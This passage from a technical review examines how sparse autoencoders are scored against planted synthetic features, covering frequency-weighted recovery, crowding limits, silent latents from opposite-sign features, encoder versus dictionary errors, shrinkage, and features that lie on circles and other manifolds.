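Firing rates in the second setting span 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction $q$ of features accounts for about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all firings. The table applies this formula to the three designs, under the simplifying assumption that each recovered exactly the most frequent features.

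| SAE | Equal weight per feature | Weighted by firing rate | Rarest recovered feature fires once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 7% | 50% | 32 inputs |
| BatchTopK | 9% | 60% | 40 inputs |
| TopK | 43% | 99% | 1,100 inputs |

TopK misses more than half of the dictionary, but the missing features account for only about 1% of firings. Someone summarising typical activations could reasonably ignore them, but someone looking for a rare behaviour could not, and wouldn't be able to tell from the weighted score that they were missing.

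MMCS, when averaged over planted features, weights them all equally but doesn't show which ones are missing. A missed feature still adds its chance-level cosine to the average. If 9% of the features were matched at 0.9 and the rest at 0.34, the MMCS would be 0.39 whether the matched features were the most common or the rarest.

A plot of recovery against firing rate avoids both problems and helps connect the two settings. A rate of 0.625%, or one firing in 160 inputs, is too rare for BatchTopK according to the last column of the table but easily frequent enough for TopK. This matches the first setting, where BatchTopK recovered almost nothing and TopK almost everything. The comparison is imperfect, because a feature may be harder to learn when others fire much more often, but it suggests that BatchTopK's difficulty began well before the rare tail.

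*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divides 16,384 planted features into five groups by firing rate and reports the share of features in each group that are matched by a latent with a cosine above 0.8. It estimates the rates from a sample of 500,000 inputs. A sample of that size would be too small to estimate the rates of very rare features, since a feature that fires on three in a million inputs would fire only once or twice. The experimenter sets the rates, so it is safer to use those values directly where the generator provides them.

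### How crowded is the space?

Before blaming the SAEs, one should check whether the features were recoverable at all. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough guide. If the dictionary is known, finding which $k$ of $N$ features are active takes a number of dimensions proportional to

$$k \ln(N/k).$$

For 20 active features out of 3,200, the rule gives about 101 dimensions, and the space has 100. The rule leaves out a constant, which is about 2 in standard guarantees for random directions, so these data are at or beyond the limit. Shi and colleagues explain that the rule applies to methods that search for a sparse code. A single linear map that works for every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, or several hundred dimensions here.

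An SAE encoder applies a linear map and a threshold, but it doesn't search for the best code. Suppose the SAE already has the planted directions and keeps the 20 largest projections. Each projection includes interference from about 20 other features, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, while an active feature adds about 1. With nearly 3,200 inactive features, many of their projections will exceed 1 by chance. Under a normal approximation, only about seven of the 20 latents kept would belong to active features. A trained encoder could do somewhat better, but the codes are hard to get right even with a perfect dictionary.

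The table compares this experiment with earlier ones. The last row uses the latents of an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B as a stand-in for the model's features.

| Data | Features (active) | Dimensions | $k \ln(N/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 (5) | 256 | 23 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 (34) | 768 | 210 |
| Choi and colleagues, smallest dictionary | 3,072 (60) | 768 | 236 |
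| Choi and colleagues, largest dictionary | 12,288 (60) | 768 | 319 |
| Plascencia | 256 (up to 8) | 64 | 28 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 (20) | 100 | 101 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 (160) | 2,304 | 981 |

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have that ratio. But they made the number of active features equal to 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 7% in the Gemma SAE. They argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since their features fire independently. Correlations between features would make it harder, but a realistic setting might also be less crowded, which would make it easier. Nobody knows how many features Gemma has, so the last row of the table can't show whether a realistic setting would be harder or easier overall.

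*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and synthetic tests that SAEs generally can't recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. Each of the 3,200 features in the first setting is individually sparse, firing on fewer than 1% of inputs, but the activations are still crowded because 20 features share 100 dimensions at a time.

However, TopK's 99.9% shows that the task was possible. The compressed-sensing rule concerns codes, and directions can be easier to learn because errors in individual codes may average out over many inputs. Crowding alone also doesn't predict success, since Plascencia's ReLU SAEs failed on data less than half as crowded by this measure.

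### Is 67% a good reconstruction?

Crowding also means that the wrong directions can explain much of the variance. In the earlier matching pursuit calculation, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each pick removes about 12% of the remaining variance, so 20 picks could explain about 92% of the total.

An SAE doesn't search in this way, so 92% isn't a fair target for it. But in such a small space, 67% isn't strong evidence of anything. The result is better described as mediocre, rather than excellent, reconstruction with the wrong features.

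Explained variance was more useful for comparing designs. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench with 20 latents active, TopK explained 90% of the variance, JumpReLU 84%, BatchTopK 80% and Matryoshka 77%. The four designs' MMCS scores were in the same order. The two measures can disagree for a design with a more flexible encoder, as they did for the matching-pursuit SAEs in the earlier SynthSAEBench comparison.

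### Why TopK did so much better

TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they choose which latents stay active. TopK chooses separately for each input, while BatchTopK chooses across a whole batch. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes.

BatchTopK should have had an advantage here because the number of active features varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Only BatchTopK can use 28 latents on one input and 12 on another.

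One known problem with pooling is what *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls the activation lottery, in which rare features with large values fill most of the places in the batch. The paper tests this by planting groups of features that differ in frequency and strength, then measuring recovery in each group. The lottery is a poor explanation for the result of Korznikov and colleagues, because they gave rare and frequent features the same distribution of strengths, and because JumpReLU, in which features don't compete across the batch, also did badly.

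In both JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a latent must exceed a threshold that stays roughly the same for every input. TopK compares latents with others on the same input, so its threshold rises when interference is high. This difference may matter a great deal in a crowded space. It would also fit BatchTopK's good results on easier data, such as its exact recovery of 50 perpendicular features when the L0 was right. In one test by Choi and colleagues with about 12,000 planted features, the average cosine was 0.45 for TopK and 0.41 for BatchTopK. Both reconstructed those data poorly, so the small gap is only weak evidence that the choice between them matters little.

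Training could also contribute to the gap. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how long they trained the SAEs on synthetic data or how they chose the starting weights. If these were the same for all four designs, they can't explain the gap by themselves, but some designs may need longer training or better starting weights. The SynthSAEBench comparison used the same hyperparameters, so it can't separate the effects of design and training either.

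As in Liu's small transformer, directions can keep changing after reconstruction has levelled off. In Plascencia's runs, the error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, while the directions kept turning very slowly. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Longer training doesn't reliably fix this, and doubling it did not help Plascencia's SAEs.

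Changes to the training method can help SAEs recover rare features. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, restarting inactive latents in the direction of the remaining reconstruction error, or adding a loss to keep latents active, substantially improved the ordinary SAEs, including on the rarest features. The paper's own method, BeFOND, still recovered more in all five frequency groups. The paper compares complete training recipes with different target sparsities, so its results don't isolate the effect of any one change.

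Starting a BatchTopK SAE at the planted dictionary and continuing to train it on the same data would narrow down the cause. If the directions stayed in place, the original problem would be that training failed to find them. If they drifted away, other directions would score better on the training objective, as they did when the L0 was too low for correlated features.

Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artefact of the simplified data, because its advantage disappeared on Gemma-2-2B. Their evidence comes from SAEs with parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. For example, a BatchTopK SAE whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while a fully trained one scored 0.90 and 0.72. Frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive with fully trained ones.

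These results are a good reason to doubt the proxy scores, but they don't show that TopK fails to recover features in Gemma. If trained directions score about the same as nearly random ones, the score can't be used to detect an advantage in feature recovery. TopK also kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, where the features are correlated and hierarchical, so its advantage doesn't depend on features firing independently.

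## Right direction, silent latent

A direction score stays high even if the latent with the right direction never fires when the planted feature is present, whereas a feature that no latent matches lowers the score. Absorption stops a latent from firing on some of the inputs that contain its feature. Bal found latents that fired on none of those inputs, in an SAE that had recovered every feature by the usual measure.

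### Two features on one axis

Bal's toy model represents 22 of its 32 inputs in eight hidden dimensions. Each input is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Bal trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents on the hidden vectors, keeping four latents active at a time. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some latent was at least 0.90.

All 22 features passed. Bal then gave the model 500 inputs that contained only feature 8. The latent matched to feature 8 never fired, although its absolute cosine with the feature was 0.9997. The same thing happened with feature 5, where the absolute cosine was 0.9998.

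Features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 points along feature 1 and fires on every input that contains it. Taking the absolute value of the cosine removes the sign, so latent 78 also counts as a match for feature 8. But when feature 8 is active with strength 0.6, the activation is −0.6 times the latent's direction. The encoder's weighted sum is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Features 0 and 5 share latent 22 in the same way.

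Bal seems to go too far in concluding that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis and that better training can't remove the problem. A latent that can't go negative can't reconstruct feature 8, so either other latents do it or the feature is missing from the reconstruction. If the columns have length one, leaving out features 5 and 8 would add about 0.033 to the average squared error. In Bal's earlier runs with the same settings, the total error was about 0.011, so other latents must have reconstructed most of both features. The simplest explanation is that the SAE also had a latent pointing along feature 8, with an absolute cosine slightly below 0.9997, and the matching rule didn't select it.

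The toy model has a third opposite pair, features 2 and 4, and the latents matched to both fired in this SAE. An SAE with 128 latents can evidently represent both ends of an axis.

### Keeping the sign

With the signed cosine, latent 78 scores −0.9997 for feature 8, so it is no longer the best match. The best match is now the latent whose direction is closest to feature 8's. The feature counts as recovered if that match is good and as missing otherwise. Reflecting the whole space could not make this correction, because latent 78 already points in the right direction for feature 1.

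One-to-one matching doesn't solve the problem if it uses absolute cosines. Suppose an SAE has a correct latent for each of the two features, with these signed cosines:

| | Latent A, fires for feature 1 | Latent B, fires for feature 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9991 | −0.9995 |
| Feature 8 | −0.9997 | 0.9991 |

The correct pairs have a total absolute cosine of 1.9982 and the swapped pairs have 1.9992, so the Hungarian algorithm would pair each feature with the latent for its opposite. The MCC would be almost perfect, and both matched latents would be silent, even though the SAE had made no mistake.

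The signed cosine is the right choice when latents can't be negative, but some SAEs allow negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent two opposing concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that this effectively doubles the dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a common workaround in ordinary SAEs is to give each axis two latents, one for each sign. The paper's own design uses one latent with a learned threshold on each side of zero. To score such SAEs against planted features that can't be negative, one should treat a latent's positive and negative values as two separate detectors.

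None of these designs can separate two exactly opposite features when both are active. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, the activation along their shared axis is 0.2, the same as if the stronger feature were active alone at 0.2. In Bal's data, both features are active on about 2.6% of the inputs where either is active.

### Firing, ablation and steering

Bal's cheapest test is the fired fraction. For planted feature $i$ and latent $j$, it uses $N$ activations $h_n$ that contain the feature:

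$$\text{fired fraction}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|f_j(h_n)| > \varepsilon\,\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the latent's value exceeds a tiny threshold $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The test takes one pass through the encoder and would have exposed both silent latents. It's a kind of recall, so a latent that fires on every input also gets a perfect score. Bal also presents each feature alone, which makes the test easier than real use, because a latent might fire for an isolated feature but drop out of the top four when other features are active.

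Ablation tests whether the latent affects the network's output. Bal switches the latent off, decodes the remaining latents and passes the result through the toy model's output stage. Specificity is the drop in the feature's own output divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs. Switching off latent 78 when feature 1 is present gives a specificity of 535. For feature 8, the specificity is zero because its latent was already off. Zero could also mean that an active latent has no effect, so Bal also reports the fired fraction.

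To test steering, Bal takes inputs without the feature, sets the latent to a fixed value and measures how much the feature's output rises. An early version of the code always pushed in the positive direction, so when a test case's latent pointed opposite to its feature, the output ReLU clipped the result and the measured effect was exactly zero. With the correct negative sign, latent 78 raises the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310, and latent 22 raises the output for feature 5 with a specificity of 203.

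Bal describes these features as impossible to monitor but easy to steer through the same latent. The steering result adds little information beyond the cosine. Setting latent 78 to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, adds almost exactly the planted direction of feature 8 to the activation, so the output for feature 8 rises, as expected. Steering is more informative in a network whose response to a direction isn't known in advance.

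### How often recovered features are silent

Bal also tested a deliberately degraded SAE that kept 13 latents active. The paper's abstract incorrectly reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the cosine bar in this SAE had latents that never fired. The 77% is 17 of the 22 represented features, and only one of those 17, feature 20, passed the bar, with a cosine of 0.92.

Bal later removed several sources of randomness from the code and retrained both SAEs. In the SAE that kept four latents, all 22 features passed and two had silent latents, as before. In the SAE that kept 13 latents, 18 features passed, and three of those (17%) had silent latents.

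In the earlier runs, the 13-latent setting recovered 11% of the features on average, with a standard deviation of six percentage points across three seeds. In the rerun, it recovered 82%. Bal attributes the change to training having reached different weights and calls it an accidental robustness check. But an SAE that recovers 82% of the features is not degraded in the same way, so the rerun provides little evidence about the original 17 cases.

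All five silent matches in the rerun came from opposite features. They involve only three pairs of planted features, because both SAEs learned from the same toy model and two of the pairs appear in both. The rates of 9% and 17% therefore depend heavily on how many opposite pairs this toy model happened to form.

On a Windows computer, the same code produced a fourth silent match in the 13-latent SAE, at a cosine of 0.92. This one has a different cause. The latent points in the right direction but narrowly misses the top 13, and tiny rounding differences determine whether it gets in. Changing the sign convention wouldn't help, because the fault is in the encoder.

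Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 hand-written concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the seven concepts that passed had a silent latent, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

### Separating dictionary errors from encoder errors

When an SAE's codes are wrong, its decoder may have the wrong directions or its encoder may fire the wrong latents. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use separate scores to distinguish these errors. They planted between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. In the 100-feature version, the activations had 47 dimensions.

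The cosine between matched directions and the ratio of their lengths measured the decoder's quality. Precision and recall, based on which latents fired, measured the encoder's, and the code MCC measured the combined result. A low cosine indicates a bad dictionary. If the cosine is high but precision is low, that indicates a bad encoder.

They also replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code for each activation by making repeated small corrections. With the planted dictionary, FISTA reached a code MCC of at least 0.95 at every size, so good codes were possible. With the dictionaries that most of the SAEs had learned, it reached about 0.15 to 0.4, roughly the same as the SAEs' own encoders. A classical method that alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary reached about 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems.

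The length ratios were close to 1, while the cosines ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across SAE designs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the learned directions are the main problem and that a better encoder can't make up for them.

The encoders also performed poorly. With 100 planted features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs fired about 90% of their latents, with a precision of about 0.1. Firing every latent on every input would give about the same precision, since ten of the 100 features are active. With 5,000 features, the ReLU SAE fired about 120 latents at a precision of 0.009, so only about one of them was correct.

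The TopK SAE is an exception to the conclusion about directions. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93, but only 49% of the latents it fired were correct. Searching for codes with its decoder gave an MCC of about 0.87, even on combinations of features that never occurred in training. In a related experiment with the same numbers of features and dimensions, the TopK SAE's own codes levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45. Most of its error therefore seems to come from the encoder.

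It isn't clear whether this holds for more features. The paper's text says TopK's advantage disappears at large sizes, but one figure caption says the cosine stays above 0.9 throughout. The largest problems may also have had too little data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training activations, so with 5,000 features, each was active only about ten times. The classical method also failed at that size, with a cosine of about 0.25.

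Choi and colleagues ran the same replacement test with a million activations and found both kinds of error. The last column of the table shows how much the search narrowed the gap between the encoder's score and a perfect 1.0, as a share of that gap.

| SAE and number of planted features | Cosine of directions | Code correlation with encoder | Code correlation with search | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
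| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| ReLU, 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| TopK, 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| ReLU, 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |

As in the earlier examples from this experiment, the search helped a lot only when the directions were good. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right for SAEs with bad dictionaries, but not for SAEs in general.

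The replacement test also can't show why a dictionary is bad. During training, the decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so a poor encoder may lead to poor directions. Choi and colleagues suspected this and trained dictionaries with a per-input search from the start. Their method recovered both directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including the one in the last row. The method also penalizes similar latents and corrects the strengths, so the search may not be the only reason for these results.

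### Matched directions with different codes

Scoring directions and codes separately is still useful for comparing training runs on a real network. When Choi and colleagues compared runs on CLIP, the ReLU SAEs agreed somewhat better on directions than on codes. The gap was much larger for matching-pursuit SAEs with 12,288 latents, where the average cosine between paired directions was 0.694 but the correlation between their codes was 0.276. Another design, iSAE, had almost the same agreement in directions (0.683) and more than twice the agreement in codes (0.588).

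Bad pairing doesn't explain the gap. When Choi and colleagues paired the latents by the images they responded to, the code correlation for matching pursuit rose only to 0.288.

Part of the explanation may be that matching pursuit picks one latent at a time and never revises an earlier value. Suppose two latents have a cosine of 0.3 and the correct strengths are 2 and 1. The first pick gets a value of 2.3, because it also absorbs part of the other latent's contribution, and the second gets 0.91. If a slightly different dictionary changes the order of the picks, it also changes their values and everything picked later.

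The test conditions probably made this worse. The SAEs used at most 32 picks per input during training but about 128 during evaluation, so at least three quarters of the evaluation picks came from a stage of the search that training had never used. The low code agreement may be due more to those extra picks than to matching pursuit in general.

### Strengths that are too small

A latent can have the right direction and fire on the right inputs, but with strengths that are too small. The L1 penalty causes this error, called shrinkage, which lowered a strength of 2 to 1.5 in an earlier example. If the latent's direction is exactly right, a penalty of $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength, so weak firings lose a larger fraction of their strength. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a strength of 2 becomes 1.75, a strength of 1 becomes 0.75, and any strength below 0.25 becomes 0.

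Most of the scores so far would not detect this error, and only comparing the strengths directly reveals it. Suppose the feature fires on 5% of inputs, with strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2. The cosine and the fired fraction are both 1.0, and the correlation between planted and learned strengths is 0.999.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a test that doesn't need planted strengths. The test keeps the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then adjusts only the latents' values to minimise the reconstruction error. If the values tend to rise, the SAE was making them too small. They rose in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

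Bal repeated the test on the toy model with about four latents active. In the L1 SAE, the values rose by an average of 22.5% and the squared error fell by 91%. In the TopK SAE, the average value changed by only 0.05%, but the squared error still fell by 65%. The TopK values were therefore also far from optimal, but some were too high and others too low, so the corrections nearly cancelled in the average.

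The refitted values are the best ones for the learned dictionary and the chosen latents, but the dictionary or the latents may be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that refitting made the codes worse when an SAE had fired the wrong latents. With planted features, it is safer to check the directions and which latents fire before interpreting the strengths.

One remedy is to penalize only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the encoder into one part that determines which latents fire and another that estimates their strengths, and keeps most of the penalty's effect away from the second. Choi and colleagues instead refit the strengths at every training step, before updating the dictionary.

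Their results suggest that shrinkage can also damage the directions. They trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on the language model Pythia-160M, using the per-input search with and without refitting. Without refitting, 9,767 latents never fired, and the average cosine between matched directions from different seeds was 0.29. With refitting, every latent fired and the average cosine was 0.84. The version without refitting needed twice the penalty to reach a similar L0, which may account for some of the damage. On CLIP, refitting raised the agreement between directions only from 0.84 to 0.85.

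## Planted features with more than one dimension

The scores so far all assume that a planted feature has a single direction, but some properties don't fit this description. Hues run in a circle, from red through yellow and blue back to red, and so do the days of the week. A network may store such a property as a circle of activations, which lies in a plane instead of along a line.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models an activation as a sum of a few features that each have their own subspace:

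$$a = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} V_i\,\gamma_i.$$

The columns of $V_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of feature $i$, and $\gamma_i$ lists the coordinates of the current point. For a circle of hues, $V$ has two columns and $\gamma = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where the angle $\theta$ is the hue.

The choice of columns is arbitrary. We can turn them by any rotation $R$ within the plane and turn the coordinates back, which gives the same activation:

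$$V\gamma = (VR)(R^{T}\gamma).$$

For one-dimensional features, sparsity determines which dictionary is correct. But if a planted feature's values lie on a circle, sparsity doesn't favor any pair of axes in the circle's plane, because almost every point has two nonzero coordinates whichever pair we pick. The feature therefore defines a plane without defining any particular direction in it.

This argument holds only if the circle is continuous. If only seven points on it occur, one for each day of the week, then seven latents that fire one at a time describe the data more sparsely than two axes do. We could just as well call the points seven ordinary features that lie in the same plane.

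### Eight latents around a circle

Suppose an SAE learns eight latents for a planted circle, spaced 45 degrees apart. To compute an MCC, we have to pick two perpendicular axes as the "planted directions". The score is 1.0 if the axes lie along two of the latents, but $\cos 22.5° \approx 0.92$ if they fall midway between latents. The dictionary is the same, so the difference comes only from our choice of axes.

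The eight latents are all different and together span the plane exactly, but one-to-one matching uses only two of them. Uniqueness, the share of latents with distinct nearest features, is 0.25, so the dictionary wrongly appears to be full of duplicates.

Principal angles compare the planes directly. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. To compute them, let the columns of $A$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and let the columns of $B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. The singular values of $A^{T}B$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

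For the eight latents, both angles are zero. Rotating the axes within the plane replaces $A$ with $AR$, which leaves the singular values unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of axes no longer matters. If the learned plane were tilted by 30 degrees around a line shared with the planted plane, the angles would be 0 and 30 degrees. Procrustes alignment would remove that tilt too, hiding a real error.

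Principal angles don't show how the latents divide up the circle. Four, eight or 24 evenly spaced latents all give angles of zero, and so do two latents only ten degrees apart. Those two would be nearly useless if strengths can't be negative, because most points on the circle would need a negative strength for at least one of them. Non-negative latents need at least three directions to cover a circle centred on zero.

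### Why an SAE divides a circle finely

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1-penalised ReLU SAEs on points from a single circle, which is a simple manifold (a smooth curve or surface). With four, eight or 24 latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent fired on its own arc, a pattern called tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew, and levelled off only after dozens.

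The penalty explains most of this. Reconstructing a point midway between two perpendicular latents takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a single latent pointing straight at it needs a strength of only 1. The table assumes an ideal code that reconstructs each point of a unit circle exactly from its two nearest latents.

| Evenly spaced latents | Lowest MCC, over all choices of axes | Principal angles | Average total strength | Arc on which each latent fires |
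|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0 and 0 | 1.27 | 180 degrees |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | 90 degrees |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0 and 0 | 1.01 | 30 degrees |

The MCC rises as the tiling gets finer, although all three dictionaries have found the same plane.

Fine tiling can cost the SAE its rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to spend on each feature $i$, which fires with probability $p_i$:

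$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

An ordinary feature needs only one latent, but an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents to a circle. Suppose a circle is present on 10% of inputs, and one more latent would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.01. The average loss would then fall by 0.001. If the SAE instead used that latent for a feature that fires on one input in 10,000, and missing the feature adds at most 1 to the loss, the average loss would fall by at most 0.0001. Adding the latent to the circle therefore reduces the average loss at least ten times as much.

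In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as latents were added, and all the others were ordinary. An SAE with 100 million latents found only three million features. More generally, if the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, latents accumulate on common manifolds when $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$.

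Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, but their evidence gives some reason to doubt it. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features usually vary in strength.

They also estimate $\alpha$ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of latents in published SAEs for Gemma 2. This looks like a mistake, because the rates fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and by their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the pile-up impossible. The estimate is rough in any case, because absorption and tiling also change how often latents fire.

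If latents tile a manifold finely, many of them should also have a near-identical neighbour. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had one. More latents in an SAE for an image model did, but they could be duplicates rather than tiles of a manifold.

The shape of a manifold affects how much a wider dictionary helps. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds and varied dimension and curvature separately. Dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. A circle is easy because three latents can reconstruct it exactly. Curvature probably matters most when a manifold bends through more dimensions than the SAE has active latents.

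### Forty-eight planted manifolds

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) planted six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments in 128 dimensions. They centred each shape on zero and scaled it to the same average size so that large shapes wouldn't dominate the loss. Each activation was the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. The manifolds need about 126 dimensions in total, so the space is barely crowded, although the random subspaces still overlap.

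They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, keeping between three and 25 active, and tested whether a small group of latents could reproduce each manifold. For a manifold that needs $k_i$ dimensions, the test picks about $k_i$ latents, one at a time, by how much of the manifold's remaining variance their decoder directions explain. It then decodes the SAE's actual code with all other latents set to zero, and compares the result $\hat m$ with the manifold's true contribution $m$:

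$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert m - \hat m \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert m - \bar m \rVert^2}.$$

Unlike principal angles, this score depends on the code as well as the directions. A group that spans the right plane but fires at the wrong times gets a low score.

Bhalla and colleagues describe three outcomes. In capture, one small group of latents reproduces the whole manifold. In shattering, many latents each cover a separate patch. In dilution, many overlapping latents cover every patch several times. Capture was best when the SAE kept about four latents.

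That peak is surprisingly low, because four active manifolds need about ten dimensions in total on average, and an SAE that keeps four latents has only one for each manifold. The scoring method may partly explain this. With 512 latents, the values that TopK keeps will nearly always be positive, and two perpendicular latents with positive values explain only half the variance of a centred circle. Four latents would be enough for a circle, and the test allows groups of up to $k_i + 2$. But once the test has picked latents along two perpendicular axes, there is no variance left by which to select the latents at the opposite ends.

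Two further measurements describe the tiling. One is the number of latents that fire on at least a tenth of the manifold's points. The other is the average distance between the points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between any two points of the manifold. Under the ideal code in the table, this ratio would be 0.73 for four latents on a circle, 0.40 for eight and 0.14 for 24, so it can distinguish dictionaries that principal angles can't.

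On a real network, nobody knows which latents belong together. Decoder directions don't reliably show this, since the latents for one circle can have perpendicular or even opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit a statistical model of which latents fire together, adjusting for how often each fires and for indirect links through other latents. Latents that capture a manifold tend to fire together, while latents that shatter it exclude one another, and both patterns reveal a group. On the planted data, the groups were clearest when the SAE kept about 8 to 16 latents. Dilution mixes the two patterns and makes the groups harder to find.

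They then compared SAE designs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where the manifolds came from prompts about days, colours, temperatures and similar subjects. Decoder directions from different designs matched only weakly, and the codes on random text matched slightly better. On inputs from a single manifold, the codes matched strongly, so the designs encoded similar geometry even though their directions differed.

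This is good evidence that a low direction score can overstate the disagreement between two SAEs. But some agreement on geometry is unavoidable because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs its inputs well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its code. Most of the SAEs they used explained about 85% of the variance or more. The planted experiment used only TopK SAEs, so nobody has yet checked the agreement between SAE designs against known manifolds.

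### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

If several sets of latents can describe the same plane equally well, training runs may learn different ones. The pairwise MCC would then be low even though every run had found the plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

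The unstable latents had structure that was shared across runs. A subspace fitted to their decoder directions in one run also closely fit those of the unstable latents in other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run recognised them about as well in another.

To test the explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength. The latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every run and matched the planted directions almost perfectly. Those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they spanned in different runs were more alike than random ones.

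A match rate of one in four is too low if the runs differed only in their latents' directions within the plane. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a latent in the plane matches any direction within 45 degrees on either side, which is a quarter of the circle. If every run had 20 latents scattered around the plane, nearly all of them would have a match. Many of the 20 probably pointed partly out of the plane.

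These planted features also differ from a circle, because each of the 20 has a true direction that the SAE failed to find. Gerasimov and colleagues show that the data contained the missing directions. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, removed the contribution of the stable latents, and grouped what was left into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the planted directions much better than the latents had. (The method needs the number of hidden features in advance, and putting the new directions into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction.)

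A subspace score would miss this failure. It works for a continuous circle, where the plane is all there is to find, but it is too lenient when 20 separate features share a plane. The experimenter knows which case applies in a synthetic benchmark and can choose the score accordingly, but nobody knows which applies in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

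### When a group score is too generous

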